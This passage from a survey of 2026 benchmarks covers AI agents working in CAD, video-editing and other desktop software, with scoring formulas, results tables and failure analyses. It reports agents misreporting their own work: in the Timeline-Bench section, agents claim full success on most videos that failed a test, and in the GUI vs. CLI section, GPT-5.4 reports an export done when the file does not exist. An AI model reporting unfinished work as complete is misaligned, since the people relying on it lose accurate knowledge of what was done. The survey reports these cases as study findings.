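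2. **Correcting mistakes.** The model attempted new tasks, and the team kept its successful attempts. A stronger model diagnosed the failed ones and rewrote them into corrected attempts. This stage used 30,000 examples.
3. **Getting the shape right.** A script can run without errors and still build the wrong part. The team collected 2,156 tasks where this had happened and used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes four scripts for each task and training favours those that score above the group's average.

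The score in the last stage depends on the Chamfer distance, *CD*, between the model's part and the correct one. It is 1 if the distance is below a small threshold *a*, and 0 if it is above a large threshold *b* or if the script fails. In between,

score = 1 − 0.99 × (log *CD* − log *a*) / (log *b* − log *a*)

Because of the logarithm, cutting the error from 0.01 to 0.001 increases the reward as much as cutting it from 0.1 to 0.01, so training keeps rewarding improvements to parts that are already nearly right.

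ComActor completed 52% of SolidWorks modelling tasks after its first training stage, 76% after the second and 81% after the third. The largest gain came from the second stage, when it learned to correct its own mistakes.

The researchers compared ComActor with general models on ComCADBench, their set of 1,000 tasks in SolidWorks, Inventor and AutoCAD. Some tasks have one part and others add work such as editing the model or calculating its mass. The table gives success rates for several groups of tasks.

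| Task | GPT-5, by screen | GPT-5, by script | GPT-5, script with an example | Claude Sonnet 4.6, script with an example | ComActor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D part, SolidWorks | 0% | 7% | 36% | 74% | 81% |
| 3D part, Inventor | 0% | 21% | 60% | 60% | 89% |
| Assembly, Inventor | 0% | 2% | 56% | 55% | 88% |
| 2D sketch, AutoCAD | 0% | 33% | 58% | 88% | 86% |
| 3D part, then an edit, SolidWorks | 0% | 7% | 40% | 77% | 75% |
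| 3D part, then its mass properties, SolidWorks | 0% | 6% | 40% | 51% | 58% |

The screen agents' zeros overstate the gap between them and the script agents, because Ai and colleagues limited the screen agents to 35 turns, and a part like those in VideoCAD takes well over a hundred actions. The script agents got only five rounds, but one script can build a whole part. The matched experiment on 440 tasks, some of them in FreeCAD, is a fairer comparison.

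A single worked example raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on SolidWorks parts from 5% to 74%, and the model then slightly beat the trained specialist on two of the groups above. A good part of the general model's weakness was therefore unfamiliarity with COM's commands, which a short example can fix. Giving the models extracts from the COM documentation worked much less well and sometimes lowered their scores. Even with an example, GPT-5's scripts ran without errors on 64% of the SolidWorks parts, but only 36% of the parts were correct.

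ComActor does less well when one task builds on another. Ai and colleagues say it succeeds on more than 80% of these chained tasks, but their figures range from 58% to 87% and average about 76%. On CADPrompt, a set of 200 parts not used in its training, ComActor's shapes were much closer to the originals than those of earlier specialised models, but 7.5% to 11% of its scripts failed to produce a part, compared with 1.6% to 6.3% for the earlier models.

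The method works only on Windows and only with applications that support COM, which rules out browser programs such as Onshape. Ai and colleagues have so far tested it only on CAD. ComCADBench's instructions state the dimensions in words, so ComActor never has to read them from a drawing, which was the difficulty in the FreeCAD task. The score for a part compares final shapes, so a plate with the right final shape would pass even if it resizes badly.

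### Writing the part as code

An agent can also skip the CAD application and write a Python program that defines the part, using a library such as CadQuery, which has commands for sketching, extruding and cutting holes. Some models specialise in writing these programs from a picture or a mesh, a surface made of small triangles, like the output of a 3D scanner.

*CADBench* (Doris, Sony and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven specialised and general models on 18,000 shapes. It measured accuracy by intersection over union (IoU), the volume the model's part shares with the correct one divided by the volume the two cover together. A perfect match scores 1.

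Given clean meshes, the specialised model CADFit scored 0.859, and three others scored between 0.67 and 0.71. The general models worked from a single picture, and the best of them, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0.412. Part of this gap comes from the input, because a picture from one side doesn't show the back of the part. Doris and colleagues also gave the general models one attempt each, without tools or a chance to correct errors.

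The researchers then gave the specialised models input unlike their training data. They roughened the meshes, and they gave CAD-Coder, a model specialised in images, sheets of four views instead of single pictures.

| Specialised model | Clean input | Altered input |
|---|---|---|
| CADFit | 0.859 | 0.808 |
| CADEvolve | 0.707 | 0.130 |
| Cadrille | 0.687 | 0.579 |
| CAD-Recode | 0.673 | 0.511 |
| CAD-Coder | 0.354 | 0.159 |

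CADEvolve makes its own pictures of the mesh before it writes any code, so the roughness probably degrades the pictures too. CAD-Coder did worse with four views than with one, although four views contain more information, because it had trained on single pictures. The general models were less accurate overall, but their scores changed little between kinds of picture.

Zhang and colleagues found the same poor generalization when they varied the parts instead of the input. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model on families of industrial parts, such as gears, springs and brackets, but held out ten families. On those ten, the model scored an IoU of 0.464, compared with 0.761 for a version trained on all the families.

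IoU also hides the errors that matter most to an engineer. Without its four holes, the plate from the beginning of this section would score 197,455 / 200,000 ≈ 0.987. With all four holes 0.7 mm out of place, it would score about 0.997, although the bolts would not go in. Zhang and colleagues write that such geometry "passes the eye but fails the caliper". In one of their examples, a model had to reproduce a standard spring whose end coils flatten so that it can stand upright, but it produced a similar-looking spring with evenly spaced coils and no flat ends.

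*CAD-bench*, a separate benchmark presented at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, checks whether parts work. It has only 17 tasks, but each has its own tests for dimensions, position, screw threads or movement. For gearboxes, a physics simulation turns one axle and checks whether the others turn correctly. Some systems wrote the code in one attempt, and others were agents that could run and revise their code.

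| Tasks | Examples | Average score, one attempt | Average score, agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 simple solids | Box, ring | 93.0% | 90.6% |
| 4 parts with features | L-bracket, slotted plate | 75.3% | 84.9% |
| 6 detailed parts | Flange, gear, small screw | 58.5% | 76.1% |
| 4 working mechanisms | Gearbox, bolt and nut | 3.7% | 14.1% |

Agents can now mostly handle plates with holes. They averaged 90.6% on a flange, a disc with a ring of bolt holes, and 85.3% on a large slotted plate. Being able to run the code and fix errors helped on all but the simplest solids. The runs date from April 2026, and many systems ran only once, so small differences between them mean little, but the drop from plates to mechanisms is too large to be due to chance.

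The benchmark's designers also scored deliberately faulty parts to test the checks. A flange whose ring of holes was 1 mm too small got 80%, which is generous because the part might not bolt on. A flange without any holes got 17.6%. A screw with a thread but no socket for the key got 62.9%.

Agents produced a valid file for the right-angle gearbox in 96.9% of their attempts, but their average score on it was 4.0%. One of the designers' own faulty examples shows how a valid file can score zero. It was a solid bar with holes where the axles of an ordinary gearbox should go. The bar was about the right size and built without errors, but nothing in it could turn.

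## Video-editing software: time, sound and picture on one screen

Unlike a CAD part, which stays the same until the designer changes it, a video changes many times a second as it plays, and much of what matters in it is sound. Editing programs lay out a video on a timeline, a horizontal strip where each clip is a block whose length shows its running time, with pictures, speech and music on separate tracks.

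### One short edit

Suppose a bakery wants a one-minute promotional video and has ten minutes of footage in which the owner answers the same questions several times. The editor might work in Adobe Premiere Pro, DaVinci Resolve or the free program Kdenlive.

The editor begins by choosing takes. Two takes may contain the same words, but in one the owner sounds more relaxed or doesn't glance away from the camera. To choose between them, the editor has to watch the footage, hear the speech and, because only one take plays at a time, remember the earlier ones.

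To trim a take, the editor drags the end of its block along the timeline until the clip stops just after the last word. The editor then adds music and shifts the cuts so that the picture changes on the beat. Both tasks require hearing the audio and placing the edit precisely.

Adding a title is closer to office work. The editor types the bakery's name and sets a font, size, position and duration. A second title forty seconds later should match the first, so the editor has to remember the settings or copy them. The editor also has to remember the resolution and file format for the export, which the client named at the start.

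Finally, the editor watches the whole minute and judges it. The middle may drag, or a shot may end before a joke lands, and the software will not show an error message for either problem.

Most professional jobs contain several of these parts. *Timeline-Bench* (Gupta, Arora and Tankala, 2026) contains 56 complete editing jobs with about 33 hours of source footage. Of these jobs, 46 involve music, 45 need titles or other on-screen text, and 30 require choosing between takes.

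### One pixel is twelve frames

At 30 frames a second, ten minutes of footage contain

10 × 60 × 30 = 18,000 frames

When a ten-minute video at 30 frames per second fills a timeline 1,500 pixels wide, each pixel covers 12 frames, or 0.4 seconds. A click that misses by five pixels moves the cut by two seconds, enough to lose half a spoken sentence. Even a perfectly aimed click can't select a single frame. Music at 120 beats a minute has a beat every 15 frames, so the beats are only 1.25 pixels apart.

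Zooming in makes editing more precise. At ten pixels per frame, a five-pixel error shifts an edit by at most one frame, but the screen then shows only 150 frames, or five seconds of the ten-minute timeline. The agent has to scroll or zoom out to see the rest. *CutVerse* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent looking at a zoomed-in timeline concluded that some clips were missing and dragged them in again, duplicating them.

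An agent can use the keyboard to cut at an exact frame. In most editing programs, an arrow key moves the playhead, the marker for the current frame, by one frame. Many also accept a typed timecode in hours, minutes, seconds and frames, so at 30 frames per second an agent can reach frame 7,412 by typing 00:04:07:02. Typing a timecode makes the position exact, as typing a dimension does in CAD, but the agent still has to work out which frame to cut at.

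### What a screenshot leaves out

A screenshot of the editing program shows one frame of the footage and none of the sound, so it can't show whether the camera shakes or a speaker stumbles over a word. The timeline often draws the sound as a waveform, which shows how loud each moment is. An agent can use the waveform to find a pause, but not to tell a word from a cough.

Taking more stills only partly helps. At one still per second, an agent sees 600 of the 18,000 frames, and a blink or a quick glance can easily fall between two stills.

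Agents that work through code usually combine stills with transcripts. Gupta and colleagues tested 16 pairings of a model with a harness, and in 15 of them the agent edited by running commands. When these agents looked at footage, they opened single frames or contact sheets (grids of small stills) 83% of the time. They used a transcription program for speech and other tools to measure loudness. Some GPT agents printed pieces of the audio file as text characters.

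Transcripts were a reasonable substitute for hearing words. The agents using code missed 5.9% of the spoken lines that the client's brief required. GPT-6 Astra, which worked only through the screen of DaVinci Resolve and had no transcription tool, missed 41.5%. Human editors found clapperboards, crew talk (in one case, someone calling "Action!") or repeated takes in 18.5% of its rejected videos.

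Part of this limit probably comes from the harness, since Gemini 3.8 Flash can watch a video with its sound, and Gupta and colleagues used it that way to judge finished edits.

### Short jobs in professional editors

For CutVerse, released in May 2026, ten professional creators recorded themselves carrying out 186 tasks in seven applications, including Premiere Pro, DaVinci Resolve, Photoshop and the effects program After Effects. A program matched the screen video to a log of every mouse and keyboard event, recording each action's type, its position and the screen at that moment. The 2.43 hours of recordings contained 3,484 actions, about 19 per task.

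The program then grouped the actions into milestones. A milestone such as adding a transition might consist of finding the effects panel, dragging a cross dissolve onto the join between two clips, and setting its edge feather to 71. A language model compared the screenshots before and after each milestone and wrote yes-or-no questions about the change. The original creators then corrected the questions.

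An agent receives only the overall instruction and works in a Windows virtual machine with mouse and keyboard. After the run, a model answers the questions from the screen images, and the agent fails the task if it misses any milestone. GPT-5.4's verdicts matched those of professional creators 98.3% of the time on 300 runs, and Claude Opus 4.6's did so 99% of the time.

The questions cover only what is visible on screen, even when the edit involves sound. One is whether the edge of an audio clip extends to fill a gap on the timeline, and an agent could pass it with a clip that sounds wrong. Others check whether a setting matches the demonstrator's value. These questions are good tests of whether an agent can carry out an operation, but they don't measure the quality of the edit.

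| Agent | All tasks | Setup, files and export | Core editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.3% | 89.0% | 45.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.2% | 87.0% | 50.4% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 51.6% | 78.8% | 35.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48.4% | 77.4% | 26.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 44.1% | 75.0% | 22.2% |

Hu and colleagues give a headline success rate of 36.0%, which matches the five agents' average on core editing, not the best score. Core editing covers timeline work, effects, sound and masking (isolating part of the picture, often following it as it moves). EvoCUA and UI-TARS, both specialised GUI models, trailed the two leading general models in every column.

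The demonstrators took only about 47 seconds per task on average, so task length can't explain much of the failure. Partial success can mislead on sound tasks, where Claude passed 92.9% of the milestones but completed only a third of the tasks.

Timelines received 46% of the demonstrators' actions, and layer and track controls another 25%. On timeline tasks, key presses and clicks each made up about 36% of the actions and drags 18.5%, so an agent that mainly clicks is poorly suited to them. In the failed runs that Hu and colleagues reviewed, agents didn't recognise unlabelled icons, missed their targets on the timeline, and kept repeating actions whose effects were hard to see on the screen.

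Hu and colleagues also blame missing actions, above all holding a key while dragging. The scores only weakly support this, because Claude did better than EvoCUA even though EvoCUA could hold a key down and Claude's list of actions had no way to do so, though the models differ in many other ways. The team also shrank Claude's screenshots to 1,280 pixels across, which was another handicap. With ten minutes of footage, each pixel would cover 14 frames even if the timeline filled the whole width.

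### Longer jobs, and what the harness changes

Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticVBench*, took the editor's screen away. Their agents work on the video files with commands and scripts, in 100 tasks drawn from the working practice of 20 industry experts. There are four kinds of task:

- **Assembly** (18 tasks): choose the clip that fits each slot of a storyboard, and join them.
- **Repair** (18 tasks): find and fix a defect in a finished video, such as an echo or two swapped shots.
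- **Sequencing** (28 tasks): put shuffled clips back in order.
- **Repurpose** (36 tasks): turn a long video into a trailer, recap or social media clip that follows a brief.

The best combination of model and harness earned an average partial score of about 31%. Film students did a sample of the tasks with ordinary editing software, with three students per task, and Cao and colleagues took the median of their scores. The students scored 95% on Repurpose, where the best agent scored 30%, and 81% on Assembly, where the best agent scored 38%. The time limit may account for some of the gap, because the agents had 30 minutes per attempt and the tasks take people from half an hour to a week.

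The scores need some decoding. In Assembly each slot has three candidate clips, and a correction for guessing sets random choice to zero. With *r* as the share of slots filled correctly,

score = (*r* − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3)

A score of 38% therefore means that the agent picked the right clip for about 59% of the slots. The Sequencing score multiplies three quantities: how close the clips are to their proper places, the longest run of clips in the right relative order, and the share of neighbouring pairs that are correct. If an agent swaps two adjacent clips in the middle of a sequence of ten, it gets

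0.96 × 0.90 × 0.67 ≈ 0.58

Such a small slip costs over 40%, so a low Sequencing score doesn't necessarily mean a jumbled video.

An agent can do a lot with stills and transcripts. In one Repair task, Claude Opus 4.7 received a Formula 1 broadcast with two stretches swapped. The grid of thumbnails looked normal. The agent transcribed the commentary, enlarged the leaderboard in the corner of the picture, and noticed that the lap count and the order of the drivers jumped out of sequence. It swapped the stretches back, and the result had the same number of frames as the file it received.

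More often, agents lost their place in the footage. In 83% of the Repurpose failures that Cao and colleagues analysed, the agent lost track of a long source, typically because it spent the whole attempt transcribing or sampling the footage and never began assembling the video. In Repair, the main problem was that agents chose the wrong moment, often missing by 15 seconds or more.

The same model's score changed by as much as 20 points depending on the harness. GPT-5.5 scored 38% on Assembly in OpenAI's Codex, 37% in OpenCode and 18% in OpenClaw. OpenClaw sends images to a second model, so the model that plans the edit never receives them. Yet GPT-5.5 got its best Sequencing result in OpenClaw, even though the planning model has to follow a story across many clips in that task. Cao and colleagues note that 20 points is about the gap between neighbouring models in their ranking, so it is risky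 to conclude from one harness that a model can't edit video.

The team also changed the instructions to find out what the agents lacked. Telling them where the defect was raised Repair scores by 13 points, and a paragraph retelling the story raised Sequencing scores by 22. In Assembly, removing the written description of each shot lowered scores by 27 points, but removing the camera movement lowered them by only one. The agents were largely matching clips to words, whereas human editors treat camera movement and shot size as main criteria.

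### When the client changes the request

Clients often change their minds during an edit. If a bakery decides halfway through that it wants a vertical video for phones, the editor has to reframe every shot without undoing the cuts that already work.

*DeskCraft* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, June 2026) tests agents in live desktop programs, including the video editor Kdenlive, the sound editor Audacity and the 3D program Blender. The benchmark has 386 tasks with fixed instructions and 152 in which a simulated user sends further messages. These can arrive after a set number of steps, in reply to a question from the agent, or when the agent declares the job finished. Automated checks compare the final project file or exported media with everything the user ended up wanting.

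The two best models, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6, completed 27.6% and 25.7% of the interactive tasks. They did best when the user asked for a specific correction to existing work and worse when an interruption forced them to replan. They scored lowest on tasks that required asking for missing information, because they tended to guess and continue, as agents did on phones. Each type of task has only 17 to 32 examples, so the ranking of types is more reliable at the bottom than in the middle.

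Agents struggled with long tasks even when nobody interrupted them. Kimi K2.6 completed 41.0% of tasks that combine a few operations but 21.6% of long workflows, and GPT-5.4 fell from 40.7% to 9.5%. EvoCUA-32B, the strongest specialised model, completed 1.0% of the long workflows. These figures pool all eleven of DeskCraft's applications, including office programs, so they reflect long desktop work in general more than video editing.

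More steps would not have helped much. When Wang and colleagues raised Kimi K2.6's limit from 100 steps to 300, it completed 13 more tasks, all by step 200. Repeated attempts helped more. On a sample of the standard tasks, its success rate was 28.7% for a single attempt, but it completed 45.6% of the tasks at least once in six attempts.

### What a program can check and what needs an editor

A program can check many properties of a video. In Gupta and colleagues' benchmark, it confirms the length and format, and rejects an edit that is silent for more than half its running time or repeats more than a second of footage. It can also compare frames with the source clips to check the order of the scenes, and transcribe the speech to check for a required line. The agents rarely fail the simplest checks. Only six of the 863 videos they delivered broke the technical specification.

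Judging a video's quality is harder, because many different edits can satisfy one brief. Cao and colleagues mostly avoid this problem. Experts turned vague standards such as "good pacing" into about 30 yes-or-no items per Repurpose task, and removed or rewrote any item that came down to preferring one plausible edit over another. Graders can apply such a list consistently, but thin work can still score well.

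The highest-scoring Repurpose run in their experiment was a 60-second recap of a short comedy called *Knead*. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the narration from the brief, generated a chord as background music, and took four clips from fixed points in the film without looking at any frames. The run cost about $0.20. The other attempts may have been even worse, but this is a strange result for a test of editing. It suggests that the list gives more credit for following the brief than for choosing footage.

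Gupta and colleagues included taste in their evaluation by asking 43 professional video editors to compare agents' videos with professional edits of the same material. The editors didn't know which was which and could answer only after watching both videos to the end with sound. They preferred the professional edit in 83.5% of 2,582 judgments and the agent's in 11.1%, and had no preference in the rest.

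Agreement between individual editors was barely above chance, but the averages for each agent were much steadier because three editors judged every video. Editors are expensive, so Gupta and colleagues also built an automatic quality test in which three models score each video from 1 to 10. An agent's video passes only if it outscores the professional one by a set margin. The team chose the margin so that agents' videos would pass about as often as editors had preferred them or called them equal. It had to be positive for all four groups of tasks, because the models' scoring would otherwise have been more lenient than the editors' judgments.

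On a single video, the test agrees with the majority of editors about as weakly as one editor agrees with the others. It is useful for ranking agents but poorly suited to deciding whether a particular video is ready for the client.

An agent completes a task only if it passes every test, including the quality test. The newest models in the comparison date from September 2026. GPT-6 Astra completed 15 of the 56 tasks, or 26.8%, when it also had written editing advice. Claude Opus 5 completed 23.2% in its maker's harness, Claude Fable 5.1 17.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 10.7%. Each agent tried each task only once, so the scores are uncertain by about 11 percentage points either way, and the results don't show which of the leading agents is best. There were 35 tasks that no agent completed.

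Of the 771 failed runs, 562 failed only on quality. When editors preferred the professional version, nearly all their notes praised something in it, such as its polish or choice of shots, while fewer than half named a fault in the agent's version. The agents changed shots 72% as often as the professionals and held their longest static shot 1.5 times as long, and editors marked them down for the slower pace.

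The agents almost always checked their own videos, but they looked mostly for defects. Only 5.5% of the problems they reported after a check concerned pacing, story or choice of shots, compared with 66% of the editors' notes. For 95.5% of the videos that failed at least one test, the agent reported full success.

### The screen, the script and the project file

Gupta and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra on the same briefs in two set-ups. In one, it edited in DaVinci Resolve by mouse and keyboard, with the footage already imported. In the other, it had a command line with FFmpeg, a program that cuts and joins video files, and libraries for making graphics in code.

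| GPT-6 Astra | Tasks completed | Passed all but quality | Editors preferred it or saw no difference | Median time | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By screen | 2 of 56 | 35 of 56 | 8.2% | 53 minutes | $41.61 |
| By code | 12 of 56 | 48 of 56 | 23.8% | 20 minutes | $8.71 |
| By code, with editing advice | 15 of 56 | 52 of 56 | 24.4% | 21 minutes | $9.76 |

Code was better, faster and cheaper, and its lead in completed tasks is too large to be chance. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the interface, though, because the agent on the screen also lost its transcription program, and with it any access to what people were saying. The matched experiment on 440 tasks, which includes video work, is a better guide to that effect.

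Even with the interface removed, the agents failed 44 of the 56 tasks, so most failures have another cause. That cause doesn't seem to be missing textbook knowledge either. With 1,909 words of advice on reading a brief, planning an edit and reviewing it, the agents completed only three more tasks, which could be due to chance. In CAD, a single worked example greatly improved a general model's scripts, but those models didn't know the commands. The video-editing agents knew the commands but couldn't tell a dull cut from a lively one, perhaps because they had never watched either kind play.

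An agent can also control an editing program without using its screen. Hu and colleagues barred their agents from programming interfaces, partly because, they argued, professional creative software mostly lacks them. But Premiere Pro and After Effects can both run scripts written in a form of JavaScript. A script could place a cut at an exact frame and leave the project open for inspection.

An agent could also edit the project file, which lists the clips, cut points and effects. Kdenlive saves its projects as structured text, and Wang and colleagues already read project files to check results. The risk is a mistake like the one GPT-5.5 made when it edited a spreadsheet's underlying XML and overwrote a row. A wrong number in the file may go unnoticed until someone plays the video. Gupta and colleagues compared using the screen only with code that works on the media files, so their results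 don't show how well either of these routes would work.

The choice also affects what the client receives. If the bakery wants the music to start two beats later, an editor with the project can slide one block along the timeline. In a finished video file, the picture and sound are already combined, and an FFmpeg script is no use to someone who works on a timeline. Gupta and colleagues' tests check only the delivered video, so an agent isn't marked down for leaving no project.

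## The same 440 tasks done by screen and by command

Comparisons of screen and code, such as the one with GPT-6 Astra in video editing, often change the tools, tasks or checks along with the interface. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues tried to change only the interface in *GUI vs. CLI*, a Yale-led study released in June 2026. One group of agents attempted 440 desktop tasks using only the screen, and another attempted the same tasks using only prepared commands. Both groups had the same instructions, starting files and checks.

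### Matching the two sides

Zhou and colleagues started with 1,000 desktop tasks from *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026). The original instructions often described the clicks, so the team rewrote them to state only the result. They dropped tasks that made sense on only one interface, added others for balance, and checked the set by hand. The final set covers 18 applications and 12 kinds of work, from spreadsheets to game development.

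In one task, the sound editor Audacity is open with an empty project. The agent must create three tracks called Drums, Bass and Synth, in that order from the top, and save the project. An agent working by screen can open the Tracks menu, add a track three times, type the names and press Ctrl+S. It gets a screenshot at each step and may use only the mouse and keyboard. It may not open a terminal or a scripting console, even by clicking on one.

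A command-side agent looks up the Audacity "skill", a documented set of commands for one application, and uses them to add and name the tracks. The skills come from a University of Hong Kong project described in *CLI-Anything* (Yang, Fan and Huang, 2026). To make a skill, a builder finds the engine or file format behind an application's windows and works out what each menu item does to it. The builder then writes commands that do the same, with an undo history and output that a program can read. The application itself still does the rendering and exporting.

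The command agent may also use the shell to find skills and read files, but it may not change a file with Python or a general editing tool. It must declare a task infeasible if no skill can do it. Zhou and colleagues wrote the rules for both agents into the prompts, so the experiment relies on the models to obey them.

### Overall results

GPT-5.4 was the best screen agent, passing every check on 260 of the 440 tasks (59.1%). The best command agent, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness, completed 212 (48.2%) but was faster, averaging 188 seconds per task against GPT-5.4's 456. Since GPT-5.5 is the stronger model, Zhou and colleagues conclude that a good interface can make up for a weaker model.

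But the difference in models also makes the comparison less clear, because GPT-5.5 ran only by command. For the three other models that ran both ways, the screen's lead is much larger.

| Model | By screen | By command |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% |

Zhou and colleagues attribute much of the command agents' weakness to gaps in the skills. The skills can't be the only reason, because GPT-5.5 completed twice as many tasks as GPT-5.4 with the same skills and harness. On word-processing documents, GPT-5.5 completed 64.1% of the tasks, and no other command agent completed more than 12.8%. Perhaps a stronger model searches longer for a working command before it gives up.

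### Repairing the missing commands

To measure the effect of the gaps, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.5 read the code of each application's skill and judge whether it could reliably produce what each check in the application's checking program looks for. GPT-5.5 judged that the skills could do so for only 37.6% of the checks. That is lower than the share of tasks GPT-5.5 completed, probably because the count includes every available check, even those the tasks rarely use, and treats partly working commands as missing.

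GPT-5.5 then wrote or repaired the missing commands, tested them against the real checks until they all passed, and updated the documentation. People inspected and approved each stage. With the repaired skills, GPT-5.5 completed 305 of the 440 tasks, or 69.3%, ten percentage points more than the best screen agent.

Zhou and colleagues call the 69.3% an upper bound because the repairs used the same checks that later graded the agent. Someone writing commands for Audacity normally doesn't know which of its many settings a user will want to change, so some necessary commands would again be missing on new tasks. The figure is therefore an estimate of how well this agent could do if its tools never lacked a command. A better model might exceed it with the same commands.

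Nobody gave the screen agents comparable help, so the repaired score helps measure how much missing commands lower the score, but it doesn't show that commands work better than the screen.

It remains open whether anyone can build such complete skills without seeing the checks. In *CUA-Universe* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent found, wrapped or wrote commands for 16 desktop applications. A small model trained on the resulting tasks roughly tripled its success rate on 160 new tasks. But Shi and colleagues built their tasks from operations they had already matched with commands, so the result doesn't show how often users would ask for something the commands don't cover.

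### How the ranking changes with the kind of work

The table shows five of the 12 kinds of work, with EvoCUA-32B, which was trained on synthetic computer-use experience, as the specialised model.

| Kind of work | Tasks | GPT-5.4, screen | GPT-5.5, commands | GPT-5.5, repaired commands | EvoCUA-32B, screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 17 | 88.2% | 35.3% | 35.3% | 52.9% |
| CAD and 3D | 49 | 46.9% | 67.3% | 73.5% | 16.3% |
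| Video and streaming | 38 | 60.5% | 60.5% | 86.8% | 31.6% |
| Spreadsheets | 36 | 61.1% | 47.2% | 41.7% | 5.6% |
| Presentations | 32 | 78.1% | 46.9% | 65.6% | 15.6% |
| All 12 kinds | 440 | 59.1% | 48.2% | 69.3% | 23.9% |

With the original skills, screen use gives better results on web tasks, spreadsheets and presentations, commands give better results on CAD, and the two tie on video. Repairing the skills puts commands ahead on video but doesn't improve their results on the web. EvoCUA is last in every row except web, where it completes nine tasks and GPT-5.5 using commands completes six.

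On the web, GPT-5.4 completed 15 of the 17 tasks and GPT-5.5 completed six, a gap too wide to be chance even with so few tasks. The gap in presentations, 25 tasks against 15, is also unlikely to be chance. The gap in CAD, 33 against 23, is borderline. The gap in spreadsheets, 22 against 17, could easily be chance, and so could EvoCUA's lead over GPT-5.5 on the web.

The CAD result also depends on the model. GPT-5.4 did better by command than by screen, 61.2% against 46.9%. Sonnet 4.6 did better by screen, 63.3% against 40.8%, and Opus 4.7 was similar. Sonnet 4.6 by screen was only two tasks behind GPT-5.5 by command. Game development is the only one of the 12 kinds of work in which all three models tested both ways did better by command.

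The category names can also make the tasks sound harder than they are. The CAD tasks include adding a sphere to a FreeCAD document and relabelling four objects, which is far simpler than building a part from an engineering drawing. The video tasks use the editor Shotcut and the recording program OBS, and the checks cover saved states, not whether a cut works. So the tie on video doesn't mean either agent can edit well.

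EvoCUA completed only two of the 36 spreadsheet tasks. Overall, it completed slightly more tasks than Qwen3.5-27B, a general model of similar size (19.3%), but far fewer than Kimi K2.6, another general model (38.6%). Wei and colleagues saw a similar weakness in the smaller EvoCUA-8B, which completed only 10.9% of the full OpenComputer set despite a published OSWorld-Verified score of 46.1%.

### Why the runs failed

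Zhou and colleagues randomly sampled 80 failed runs in which GPT-5.5 used commands and 80 in which GPT-5.4 used the screen, then assigned each run one main cause of failure.

On the command side, 93.8% of the failures came from skills that lacked an operation or didn't work as documented. In the relabelling task, GPT-5.5 found the FreeCAD skill, but the skill was built for its own project format and crashed on the FreeCAD file. The agent found no other command for the job and declared the task infeasible.

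Most of the remaining command failures involved defaults that a graphical program fills in automatically. In one task, the agent had to add a sphere with a radius of 15 mm and label it "Planet". FreeCAD also gives every object an internal name, which for a sphere made from the menu is "Sphere". GPT-5.5 used "Planet" for both the label and the internal name. The check looked for an object named "Sphere", found none, and failed the agent on the type, radius and label as well. The instruction never mentioned the internal name, so using identical checks isn't always equally fair to both interfaces.

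The wording of a task can also favour commands. One task lists the keys to change in Zoom's settings file. A screen agent isn't allowed to edit that file directly, so it has to find the matching options in Zoom's menus. GPT-5.4 ended that run with the virtual background still off.

Of the screen agents' failures, 61.3% came from errors in carrying out a sequence of operations and 38.7% from not finding the right control. In one task, the agent had to draw a four-page diagram of a software system, with named boxes on every page. All the command agents passed and all the screen agents failed. In the runs that Zhou and colleagues describe, the screen agents reached the step limit with only part of the diagram drawn. Another task required adding three labels to an Audacity project and exporting them to a text file. GPT-5.4 put the labels at the right times, clicked through an export dialog and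 reported that it was done, but the file didn't exist.

That last run shows a limitation of the percentages. Zhou and colleagues recognised agents' failure to check their work as a separate problem, but they counted such runs under whichever other failure occurred with it. Dong and colleagues' audit gave such problems their own category, and they were the most common cause of failure there.

The repair experiment also casts doubt on the 93.8%. GPT-5.5 had failed 228 tasks, and repairing the skills produced a net gain of 93. Repairs should have fixed nearly all the failures if missing or faulty skills had been the whole explanation for those runs. Many runs probably had a second problem that the missing command hid, such as choosing the wrong commands or combining them badly.

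Zhou and colleagues also tested whether screen agents fail because they don't know the steps. They rewrote the instructions for 176 tasks to spell out the menus, dialogs and order of operations. GPT-5.4 then completed 106 of the tasks, up from 105, and its average time fell from 397 to 315 seconds, so the directions saved some searching. Gan and colleagues' written guides for websites had a similarly small effect. A screen agent that knows the steps still has to find each control, keep track of what it has done and get through a long series of actions without error.

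### How an interface represents the work

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the advantage depends less on a task's subject than on how each interface represents the task. Diagrams are their main example. Even in visual design, GPT-5.5 using commands completed 28 of the 51 tasks, while GPT-5.4 using the screen completed 24. One of these tasks was to draw a computer cluster as 12 named boxes with connections between them. An agent using commands can write this as a list of boxes and a list of links, while a screen agent needs dozens of placements, drags and text entries.

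Command agents can fail when their skill leaves out something that the screen interface shows. In a task that asked for four chapter labels in an Audacity project, every screen agent passed because Audacity has a visible procedure for adding labels, but every command agent failed because the original skill couldn't reliably create them.

The repairs provide better evidence than single examples because they changed the commands but not the subject area. In audio, GPT-5.5 rose from 42.9% to 81.6%, passing GPT-5.4's 73.5% on the screen. In tasks with the note-taking program Obsidian and the reference manager Zotero, it rose from 22.4% to 81.6%, against 42.9% on the screen. But web results didn't improve, and spreadsheet results got slightly worse. Complete commands weren't enough there, and the experiment doesn't show why.

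The checks also limit what the benchmark can contain. A program has to be able to confirm each result, so Wei and colleagues had already left out 17 tasks that needed someone to look at the finished work, for example to see whether an arrow joins two boxes. Yang and colleagues argue that if a program can inspect a result, it can often construct it too, which would make the whole set unusually suitable for commands. A diagram with the right boxes and links might pass even if the boxes overlapped, which a screen agent would be more likely to notice.

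The choice of tasks can easily determine whether screen agents or command agents do better. When Gu and colleagues compared agents on 45 phone tasks chosen to favour commands, all three command agents beat all three screen agents.

### Coding without the restrictions

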